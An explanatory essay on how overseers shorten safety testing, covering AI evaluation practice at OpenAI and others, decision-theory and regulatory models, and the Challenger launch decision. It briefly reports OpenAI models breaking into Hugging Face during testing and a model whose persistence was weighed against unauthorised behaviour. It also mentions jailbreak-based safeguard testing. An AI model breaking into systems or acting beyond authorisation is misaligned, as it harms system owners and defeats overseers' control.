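# When Political Overseers Push Technical Teams to Shorten AI Safety Testing

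## Who tests, who decides, and how testing gets shortened

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers only days with its newest AI models, compared with the six months GPT-4's testers had in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

Technical teams and their overseers have had much the same dispute over spacecraft, airliners and medicines. In each field, a technical team of engineers, scientists or reviewers tests a product and judges whether the results show it is safe enough. The overseer is the person or body with authority over the team, and may be political (a politician or official) or executive (a company's management). The testing window runs from when the team gets access to the product until the planned release date. Someone other than the testers often makes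 the release decision, which is whether to launch, approve or deploy the product.

Testers and overseers can both misjudge when to release a product. A release is premature if the product has a serious flaw that more testing would have found, and a delay is needless if further testing is worth less than the benefit people lose by waiting. Testers tend to get the blame for premature releases and overseers the complaints about needless delays, so they can disagree about a date even when everyone is honest.

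### What the testers do

There is no perfect answer to how safe a given AI model is, but tests are the best tool available, according to *AI Safety Evaluations*, an introduction for policymakers from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI is a convenient example because it publishes the rules it tests by.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testing starts with what a model can do. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. These are helping with biological and chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. The biological weapons tests cover five stages from the first idea to the release of the agent, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because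 they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. Automated tests come first, and if they leave doubt, slower work such as probing by human experts or laboratory studies can follow.

OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people keep finding better ways to prompt and equip a model after its release. Testing time therefore matters, because testers who find no dangerous ability have shown only that they did not find one with the methods and days they had. Finding one more or less proves that the model has it.

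Testers then try to defeat the safeguards. They use jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and they try to open accounts without being detected. They also check whether the company's monitoring catches misuse before it does much harm.

Outsiders do some of this work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements: independent groups run their own tests on early versions of a model, reviewers check the company's methods, and specialists try out realistic tasks from their field. The outsiders sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a newer arrangement in which four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work on site.

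All of this is written up in reports, one on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards. The safeguards report covers the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works, how much risk remains, and any notable limits of the information. A team that ran out of time would list the work it left undone among those limits.

### Who makes the release decision

At OpenAI the reports go to a Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by the company's leadership. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. Under the rules it cannot "filibuster", meaning it cannot stop a launch by withholding its opinion. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to launch, and the board of directors can reverse that decision.

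Amazon's rules are similar. Its testers report any model that crosses a danger threshold to senior leadership, who then review the safeguards report as part of a "go/no-go decision". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes the passage, gives Amazon 10% on whether it has designated people who can challenge management over risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved slightly towards outside control. According to its list of policy changes, since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, may request outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewers. These powers do not include a say over whether a model is released.

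Governments have the final say over the release of some products. In the United States, a new drug cannot go on sale until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and a new airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But a regulator may delegate some testing to the manufacturer's own employees, as the FAA did with Boeing's 737 MAX.

For AI, the usual American arrangement is weaker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests advanced models under agreements with the companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, covering evaluations both before and after release. These agreements provide for testing, but the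 company still decides whether to release a model unless the government uses another legal power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a system closer to drug approval, in which regulators would eventually authorise high-risk models based on independent tests and could first require more tests or stronger safeguards.

### The technical question and the value question

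Most of these disputes mix the technical question of what the tests show, and how sure the team is, with the value question of how much risk is worth taking for the benefit of releasing now. OpenAI's rules roughly separate the two. The advisory group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and the chief executive decides whether to accept it.

There are good reasons to let an overseer decide how much danger the public should bear for a faster cure or a more useful program. That is a question of values, and skill at testing gives no one special authority to answer it. A minister answers to voters and an executive to a board, and it seems right that someone who can lose their job over a bad choice should make it.

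That authority does not extend to test results. If a model gets a novice past a hard step in making a pathogen in eight trials out of ten, a minister's order cannot reduce that to two. An overseer who has the figure changed also corrupts every later decision based on it, because the board, the public and the next official will underestimate the risk. If an accident follows, it will look as if the testers called the product safe and nobody knowingly took a risk. Because testers can make mistakes, the overseer may still dispute a finding with evidence or ask for a second opinion.

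The questions are harder to separate than this suggests. OpenAI asks its advisory group whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. No experiment can establish what counts as sufficient, so somebody has to set that standard, preferably before the results come in. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also considers the science "too nascent" for independent tests to certify a system as safe. An honest technical answer will therefore often be that the team found nothing alarming in a week and did not have time for certain tests. An overseer can decide that this is good enough, but should not remove the mention of the tests that were not run.

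In the case of OpenAI's Astra model, a test finding and the release decision affected each other. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, that further tests had led it to rate the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating allowed release only with stronger safeguards. The conditions for release were also changing. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the framework, after Astra had come near the critical threshold. Openly changing a standard is a value decision that a company may make. But if it does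 so while a product is approaching the old standard, people will wonder whether the product was made to fit the standard or the standard was changed to fit the product.

### Ways to shorten a test

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. They argue that testers with three weeks or less can find the obvious weaknesses using existing tools, but usually lack the time to design new tests, build the software a particular model needs to show its full ability, or rerun failed tests. Extra time can also show that an apparent danger was a false alarm.

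Cutting days is only the most visible method. The others can do as much damage with the calendar untouched:

- Fewer days: the testing period in a US executive order on AI went from 90 days to 30.
- Narrower scope: testers share one connection with a usage cap and cannot run large tests before the release date, as some told Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).
- An earlier version in place of the final one: outsiders test a version from partway through development, and the company goes on changing the model.
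- Late access: testers first see a model just before its public release, although OpenAI's models broke into the AI-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026 while still in safety testing.
- Fewer testers: the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.
- Waived requirements: OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them.
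- Tests moved to after release: outsiders get only the commercial product, whose guardrails can hide what the underlying model is able to do.

Before making an exception under its framework, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The exception is the closest of these examples to a written waiver, and it is fairly open.

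Because the methods can stand in for one another, the number of days spent testing is hard to interpret without knowing what the testers had to work with. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post by annawang (2026), points out that much also depends on when the count starts. It could start from the first saved version of a model, the final one, or any version similar enough to the one the company ends up using. The post proposes tying the count to an exact version. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor and could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later.

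Longer testing windows also have drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues note that they take up company staff time, may delay release, and give the model more time to change, so a month of testing may examine a model less like the released one than a week spent on the final version would. Outside testers also have little power to negotiate. Companies grant access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". He attributes short windows and limited access to that dependence.

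### Pressure, override or deadline

Not every shortened test is an abuse. Undue pressure is an attempt to change a technical finding, or cut the work behind it, by means other than evidence or an open decision to accept the risk. In an override, someone with authority openly decides to release the system despite the technical team's objection. An ordinary deadline sets a date and leaves the team free to report what it found by then and what it did not have time to test.

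OpenAI's shorter tests of April 2025 could have been the result of an ordinary deadline, an override or undue pressure. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary of a Financial Times report, attributes the story to eight people familiar with the matter and places the cuts in the context of OpenAI's race to keep its competitive edge. Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI issued the current version of its framework, in which it argued that more frequent releases call for automated tests that can keep pace. If those tests are an adequate substitute for the slower ones, six months is the wrong basis for comparison, and the testers had a tight but ordinary deadline. If the testers objected and the chief executive heard them out, accepted the added risk and was prepared to say so, it was an override, which the company's rules permit. If managers shortened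 the testing so that awkward results would not turn up before launch, or let testers understand that objecting would hurt them, it was undue pressure.

To tell these cases apart, which one cannot do from the number of days, one would need to know whether the testers wrote down what they had left out, whether the person deciding on the release read it, and whether that person recorded that they accepted the risk.

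### What the evidence can show

Evidence on these disputes includes theoretical models, accident inquiries and agency records, each with different limits. Researchers can use a model to calculate when another week of testing is worthwhile, given assumptions about the chance of a flaw and the harm it would do, but the model can't supply the true values for an actual product. Accident investigators can often demand documents and question witnesses, so they can reconstruct who knew what and when. But they also know the outcome, and a warning that looks plain in hindsight may have been one of dozens at the time. Agency records are better in this respect because reviewers wrote down their objections before anyone knew the outcome, though the records omit what people said by phone.

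Statistical studies of hundreds of decisions are the best way to estimate how much a deadline changes results in practice, though they cannot show why any one reviewer signed. Surveys record whether testers say they feel pressure, but the results depend on who chooses to answer. Experiments can isolate the effect of haste, usually on volunteers with little at stake. Much of the evidence about AI companies comes from insiders, who are often anonymous and seldom neutral, and outsiders can rarely check their accounts. Government documents establish what an order or agreement requires, but not whether anyone complied.

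Another weakness of the individual cases is that most became public because something blew up, crashed or leaked. If an agency makes 100 launches and two fail, inquiries might find that managers had hurried the testers both times. The findings would be the same whether managers hurried the testers on all 100 launches, so that 2% of the hurried launches failed, or only on those two, so that every hurried launch failed. Such inquiries can establish that pressure occurred and sometimes how it contributed to a failure, but not how common it is or how often it does no harm.

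Cases in which the testers prevail are easier to miss. One made the news in September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems said the version "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety* (2026). Even in this case, the Wall Street Journal reported the story first. Contracts probably keep more cases out of the record, since a tester who needs a company's approval to publish, and its goodwill to see the next model, has reason not to disclose that testing was shortened. Distinguishing between the two versions of the 100 launches would require a count that includes the uneventful ones.

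## What theory says about how long to test

Even with a complete count of hurried launches, one would need some idea of how much testing each launch should have had. A manager who cuts a test from 60 days to 30 may be taking a reckless chance or preventing a waste of time, depending on how useful the other 30 days would have been.

### A formula for the testing window

Suppose a product has a serious flaw with probability p. If the flaw is there, testers find it at a rate of λ per day, so the chance that they have still missed it after T days is e^(−λT). Releasing the product with the flaw costs L, and each day of waiting costs c, in the same units as L. The expected loss from a testing window of T days is

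pLe^(−λT) + cT

The first part is the expected harm from a missed flaw, which shrinks as testing goes on. The second is the cost of delay, which grows by the same amount every day. The best moment to stop comes when another day would remove only as much expected harm as the day itself costs, which gives

T = ln(pLλ/c)/λ

where ln is the natural logarithm. This holds if pLλ is greater than c. Otherwise even the first day of testing costs more than it saves, and the best window is zero.

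Suppose the chance of a flaw is one in ten (p = 0.1), the cost is 1 per day (c = 1) and the finding rate is λ = 0.05, which gives testers roughly a 5% chance each day of catching a flaw they have so far missed. With these made-up figures, the best window depends on L.

| Cost of releasing with the flaw (L) | Best window | Chance of releasing with the flaw | Expected loss, best window | Expected loss, no testing |
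|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8 days | 6.7% | 28 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 32 days | 2% | 52 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 78 days | 0.2% | 98 | 1,000 |

The best testing window grows much more slowly than the harm, L. Once some testing is worthwhile, each doubling of L adds 14 days, so two people whose estimates of the harm differ by a factor of two will disagree by only two weeks about when to stop. Stopping too early also raises the expected loss more than stopping too late. With L at 1,000, the expected loss is lowest, at 52, if the team stops on day 32. Stopping 25 days early, on day 7, raises it to 77, while stopping 28 days late, on day 60, raises it only to 65.

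Disagreements about p and λ are technical, because test results and past experience bear on them. People who disagree about L or c mostly differ in their values, although engineers can estimate how many people a flaw would injure. The requested date alone doesn't show which kind of disagreement is involved, because p and L appear in the formula only as a product. An engineer who thinks the flaw is twice as likely as the minister does will want 14 more days of testing, and so will one who thinks the harm would be twice as bad. The minister may openly overrule the second engineer, but should give the first one evidence for the lower estimate of p.

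The finding rate, λ, has a less obvious effect. With L at 1,000, halving λ to 0.025 lengthens the best window from 32 days to 37, because slower testers need more time. If λ falls to 0.01, the best window drops to zero, because the tests are too weak to justify even one day of waiting. So when testers complain that their methods are poor, an overseer could respond with either more time or none and be consistent with the model, and better methods may be worth more than either. Cutting staff can do harm even if the date doesn't change. A cut that halves λ raises the lowest achievable loss from 52 to 77.

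The formula assumes that testers find flaws at a constant rate, although they usually find the easy ones first. It also assumes that finding a flaw is as good as fixing it, but a discovery is worth less if the repair takes a month or introduces a new fault.

The model also leaves out anything learned after release. A developer who can spot trouble in use and withdraw the product within hours has a smaller L, and can reasonably test for less time. This doesn't apply to a spacecraft after launch or an AI model whose files anyone can download and keep, because neither can be withdrawn.

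The formula sets the testing window in advance, but real testers can respond to what they find. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains a 1988 solution by the statisticians S. R. Dalal and C. L. Mallows, who treated choosing a shipping date as a series of decisions and looked for the stopping rule with the lowest expected loss. In the example with L at 1,000, a team that can release as soon as it has found and fixed the flaw should keep testing for up to 34 days if it finds nothing. This limit is slightly longer than the fixed window because the team can stop early if it finds and fixes the flaw.

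### When to let the testers decide

An overseer could ask the team for p and λ, supply L and c, and calculate the date. But the team may have its own view of L and c, and can get the date it wants by skewing its estimate of p. The overseer must then either rely on slanted advice or let the team decide.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that an overseer often does better by handing the decision to the better-informed team than by keeping it and asking for advice. Suppose the testing window that best serves the overseer's values is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 days. The team knows the right figure but always prefers 10 days more. If the team decides, testing runs 10 days too long. If the overseer decides on the team's advice, the team exaggerates, the overseer discounts the figure, and the team exaggerates more in response, until no exact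 figure is believable. The team can credibly say only whether the right window is shorter or longer than 30 days, and the overseer responds by setting 15 days or 65. The team has no reason to lie about this, since it prefers 15 whenever the right figure is below 30 and 65 whenever it is above. But the overseer's choice is wrong by 14.5 days on average, compared with 10 if the team had decided.

If the two sides differ by more than 25 days, even this crude advice stops being useful, and the overseer does better to ignore the team and set 50 days, which is wrong by 25 days on average. Similarly, Dessein found that, in general, an overseer should delegate to a better-informed expert as long as their conflict is not too large relative to the overseer's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the overseer worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

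That would be awkward for companies such as OpenAI, where a safety group advises and the chief executive decides, but the result depends on the kind of decision. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, found that advice can do as well as delegation when the choice is yes or no. Dessein's case for delegation is therefore stronger for setting the length of a test than for the final vote on release. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* models a minister who hears from a junior expert through a senior official. If the official is biased in the opposite direction from the expert, the official's filtering can make the advice useful enough to reverse Dessein's conclusion.

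How candidly an expert gives advice also depends on who controls related decisions. Alonso (2009) found that sharing control with an expert improves communication when the activities they control reinforce each other and worsens it when one can replace the other. Testing time and safeguards often seem to be substitutes, since a strong safeguard can partly make up for a short test. If so, one party should control both.

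None of these models includes public accountability as a benefit, and a minister who delegates a decision about public danger gives up some accountability. A reasonable compromise is for the minister to state L and c, or an acceptable level of risk, beforehand and let the team decide how long to test. The two sides then have less to disagree about, and voters can still see who chose the risk.

Threats make the advice worse. In the example with L at 1,000, a 32-day test catches 80% of flaws. If testers report everything they catch, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 2%. If they hide half of what they catch because they fear punishment, the chance after a clean report is about 6%. The clean report looks the same in both cases, so an overseer who does not know about the fear will release at about three times the risk he believes he is taking. If he does know, he has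 to discount every clean report, including the honest ones, and may delay products that are safe.

### Blame and the decision to stop waiting

Officials and executives rarely bear all of L or all of c. A premature release leaves injured people, a named product and a signed document, while a needless delay leaves much less evidence of harm. If a patient dies while a useful drug is under review, the death looks like any other death from the disease, and the family may never hear of the drug.

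This changes the window an official would choose. With L at 1,000, the best window for the public is 32 days. An official and an executive could both have the technical facts right and still choose differently. An official who takes the full blame for harm but feels only a fifth of the cost of delay would choose 64 days. An executive who bears the full cost of delay but only a fifth of the harm would not test at all.

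Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) argue that drug regulators are in the same position as the official, and are too cautious because the victims of delay are invisible. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that fear and pressure from the media and Congress made the agency increasingly restrictive over two decades.

In *Protection without Capture*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2004) describes drug approval as a choice of when to stop waiting. As trial results come in, the regulator updates its estimate of how dangerous the drug is. Each extra month of waiting brings more information, but less than the month before. Approving the drug satisfies the company and the patients who want it, but puts the agency's reputation for protecting the public at risk. Carpenter argues that a recall cannot repair that reputation,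 because observers will conclude that the agency made a bad decision. The regulator therefore treats approval as irreversible.

The best policy for such a regulator is to approve once its estimate of the danger falls to a barrier. The barrier equals the value of approval, suitably discounted, minus the value of waiting for more information. Early in a review the regulator is very unsure, so waiting is worth a lot and the drug has to look much safer than break-even. As the uncertainty shrinks, the barrier rises towards break-even. A regulator following this rule will hold back some drugs whose benefits already seem to exceed their dangers. Part of the reason is that it is valuable to learn more before an irreversible step, though outsiders may see the delay as timidity.

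Political pressure enters Carpenter's model through the value of approval, which depends on how many people have the disease, how many treatments they already have, and how many citizens will lobby for each patient. A higher value raises the barrier and speeds up approval, even if nobody contacts a reviewer or alters a result.

In the model, companies that submit many drugs get faster approvals even if no one at the agency favours them, because the regulator is less uncertain about their products. Within limits, a familiar company with a worse than average safety record can get approval faster than an unknown one. A quick approval for a large firm is therefore weak evidence of favouritism or undue pressure.

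If lobbying shortens reviews, some victims of delay must be visible. In a 2002 study of FDA reviews, Carpenter found shorter times for diseases with richer patient organisations and more media coverage. Deadlines also draw attention to delay. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter explains that investors, financial analysts and patient groups put pressure on the agency as a deadline approaches, so missing it mainly damages the agency's reputation. Whether deadlines make approvals less safe is a separate, statistical question. Critics are probably right that the FDA is too cautious where the patients are few, poor or unaware of the drug, but their argument does not carry over easily to AI. The companies and investors who lose from a delayed model know what the delay costs them, while the people a flawed model might harm are scattered and mostly do not yet know they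 are at risk.

### When the company pays for the tests

Carpenter's regulator can wait for trial results at no expense to itself, but the company running the trials must pay for them and may give up. Henry and Ottaviani (2019) study this conflict in *Research and the Approval Process*. In their model, a company pays for research as long as it lasts and earns a fixed benefit from approval, whether the product is good or bad. An evaluator, such as a regulator or a group of doctors, gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both see every result and share the same running estimate of the chance that the product is good.

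If the evaluator had to decide immediately, it would approve the product whenever the chance that it is good exceeded a break-even point. If approving a good product gains 1 and approving a bad one loses 4, the break-even point is 80%. The company abandons its research if the chance falls so low that success is too unlikely to justify the expense.

What happens in between depends on who holds the power. If the company can make a single take-it-or-leave-it application, it tests only until the evaluator is barely willing to approve. Henry and Ottaviani compare this to the early days of American drug regulation. If the evaluator can keep asking for more evidence, as the FDA could after a 1938 law, it holds out for a higher standard. The company then expects testing to take longer and cost more, so it gives up sooner when early results are bad. A tougher standard therefore produces more evidence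 about promising products but less about doubtful ones, some of which would have turned out to be good.

The evaluator and the company both do better if the evaluator commits to a standard in advance, an arrangement Henry and Ottaviani associate with the FDA after 1962. The best standard to commit to is lower than the one the evaluator would otherwise demand, because the promise of a lower standard keeps the company testing. The promise has to be binding, since the evaluator will be tempted to ask for more once the company has paid for the research. Developers therefore have reason to complain about shifting requirements.

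More surprisingly, Henry and Ottaviani find that the sum of both sides' gains can be higher when the company makes a take-it-or-leave-it application than under a committed evaluator. If research were free and nobody minded waiting, the committed evaluator would do better because it would make no mistakes, while a company with the upper hand would get too many bad products approved. The ranking reverses if research is expensive enough or delay reduces the gains enough.

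It would be rash to apply that to a company under pressure to launch, because the model assumes that everyone sees the results and that the company reports them truthfully. An overseer in this model can stop the research but cannot hide a finding, which is what people fear in these disputes. Harm to outsiders is another problem, because if the evaluator is a customer who bears none of the danger from, say, a model that helps someone make a pathogen, the evaluator's break-even point is too low from the start. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, instead let the firm know more than the regulator. They find that with short testing, wrongful approvals are more likely among large firms and wrongful rejections among small ones, and that long testing reverses the pattern.

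McClellan objects to the fixed standard. When bad results bring a company close to quitting, a regulator may do better to relax the standard so that the research continues. Henry and Ottaviani reply that their main welfare result still holds with this change. But McClellan's version also predicts that longer trials will be associated with more wrongful approvals, because the trials that run long are often those in which bad results led the regulator to relax the standard. He found that pattern in FDA data.

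### Racing against other developers

When a company has a rival, each day of testing gives the rival more time to finish first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this for AI in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The project succeeds with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity", so at full enmity a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

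Suppose capability ranges from 0 to 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Two teams at full enmity each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams at full enmity each choose one fifth, and the chance rises to 80%. If two teams have half as much enmity, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. Each team cuts safety because the others do, not because it is careless or misinformed.

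In the testing formula, a race raises c, the daily cost of delay, for the company but not for the public, which loses little if a rival launches first. With L at 1,000, a company that sets c at 5 instead of 1 would skip testing altogether. An executive could therefore be right that another month of testing is too long for the company, even though the public could easily wait.

The model also implies that information increases the danger. In the two-team case at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities, and stays at 67% if they learn each other's as well. Teams that discover they are nearly level have the most to gain from skimping on safety. But this conclusion depends on the assumption that the team with the top score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager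 (2023) added luck, so that a small lead makes victory more likely but not certain. They found that rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, and that making everyone's capability public is safer than each side knowing only its own, unless small leads are nearly decisive.

A deeper problem is that the teams in the 2013 model choose only once and cannot react to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms decide how long to keep advancing, and once the danger is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. The heads of two AI companies have expressed a similar preference. When asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. In the model, if each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, and each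 knows the other is rational, neither continues past a definite limit. If detection is slow or the firms have little trust in each other, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again as safety research advances. Firms race when risk is low, show mutual restraint when it is high, and may do either when it is in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until deployment, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. Openness about what rivals are doing now is therefore valuable, because it lets each firm match the other's restraint, whereas openness was not valuable in the earlier model.

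People do seem to react to rivals in this way, at least in a game. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races between states, predicts instead that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind will wait until it has caught up before using a risky technology. The experiment is a reason to doubt that real laggards would wait, although its participants were not running AI companies.

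In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. In his model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months. These figures are illustrative, because Gan takes the 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a published scenario, then sets the strength of competition to produce that pace. The model is more useful for comparing remedies. Outside audits can lower the risk by prompting more safety work, but each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so a company that lengthens its own tests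 gets much less safety than it would from a rule binding all the labs.

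## Accident inquiries: the space shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX

The fullest record of how a technical team came to withdraw a warning concerns the night before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, questioned the people involved within weeks and collected the charts and faxes they had exchanged.

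### The night before Challenger's launch

Two solid-fuel boosters lifted the shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol built them in sections in Utah, and each joint between sections had a pair of rubber O-rings to stop hot gas escaping. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised Thiokol's work. Marshall's managers reported to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston, and Aldrich reported to Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters, who headed the chain of command for launches.

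High winds stopped a launch attempt on 27 January, and NASA rescheduled for 9:38 the next morning. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes what followed almost hour by hour. At about 1 p.m. a Marshall manager asked a Thiokol colleague whether the company was worried about the coming cold, so NASA itself prompted the objection it later resisted. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier flight, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, wanted an engineering decision, not a management one, so he asked for Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to be involved.

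In a first conference call, at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager on the call, took this as a recommendation to delay and thought Aldrich should know. His superior at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, who was also on the call, thought Thiokol had raised some questions that needed looking into, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

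The second call began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, explained that a joint flexes when the booster ignites, and the first ring has a fraction of a second to move and close the gap. Cold rubber is harder and moves more slowly. If the first ring moved too slowly, the joint might have opened too far for the second ring to work. On the 53°F flight a year earlier, hot gas had got past the first ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. Speaking for Thiokol, Lund concluded that NASA should not launch with the rings below 53°F.

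The evidence that cold impaired the seals was suggestive but incomplete. In Thiokol's bench tests, a squeezed ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the metal moved away. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, had contrary evidence from two tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, though in a test device and not a real joint. Someone on the call also pointed out that a flight at 75°F had leaked soot. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't, but he had seen that the soot from the colder flight was blacker and covered more of the joint.

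NASA and Thiokol already had the data for a better argument. The managers looked only at the flights with damaged rings, which had temperatures scattered between 53°F and 75°F, and saw no pattern. When the Rogers Commission included the flights without damage, it found ring damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the investigators knew what they were looking for when they chose where to divide warm from cold. Still, plotting the existing data would have shown the pattern without another month of testing.

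Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's booster programme chief, for his recommendation, and Kilminster would not go against his engineers. Mulloy then argued that the data did not change the case for flying, because the second ring would seal if the first was slow. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Witnesses at the launch site remembered Mulloy asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

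Mulloy told the Commission that he might have used some of those words, and that his point was reasonable. Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the evening before a launch, after 24 flights without it. Thiokol had begun the evening asking for a delay of a few hours, while Mulloy was thinking of a minimum temperature that could keep shuttles on the ground until spring. Nobody seems to have proposed delaying this one launch and arguing about the rule afterwards.

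At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and Thiokol's people talked for half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their case again, with a sketch and photographs of the soot, and stopped when they saw that it was having no effect. By Boisjoly's account, Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager agreed that the rings could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching.

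Kilminster came back on the line at 11 p.m. and recommended launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Marshall asked for the recommendation in writing. McDonald, who had not signed the recommendation, kept arguing with the NASA managers beside him in Florida and told them he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. Mulloy and Reinartz then telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director all testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objection.

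Thiokol changed its technical finding, and the officials with authority to launch did not override the engineers' objection, because they did not know about it. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself "at the urging of Marshall and contrary to the views of its engineers", to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy and Hardy offered technical arguments, and there is no testimony that anyone threatened the contract. It still looks like undue pressure because the burden of proof shifted. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night it was trying to prove the motor would fail. Boisjoly accepted that managers may hear engineers out and decide against them. But Thiokol's fax to NASA presented the managers' judgment as the company's technical assessment and did not mention that its engineers still disagreed.

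Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could never have proved what was asked of him. He could not have correctly proved that all the joints would fail, because five of them held even on the day of the accident. If the sixth had held too, people might have remembered the call as one in which Marshall persuaded a nervous contractor to drop a needless delay.

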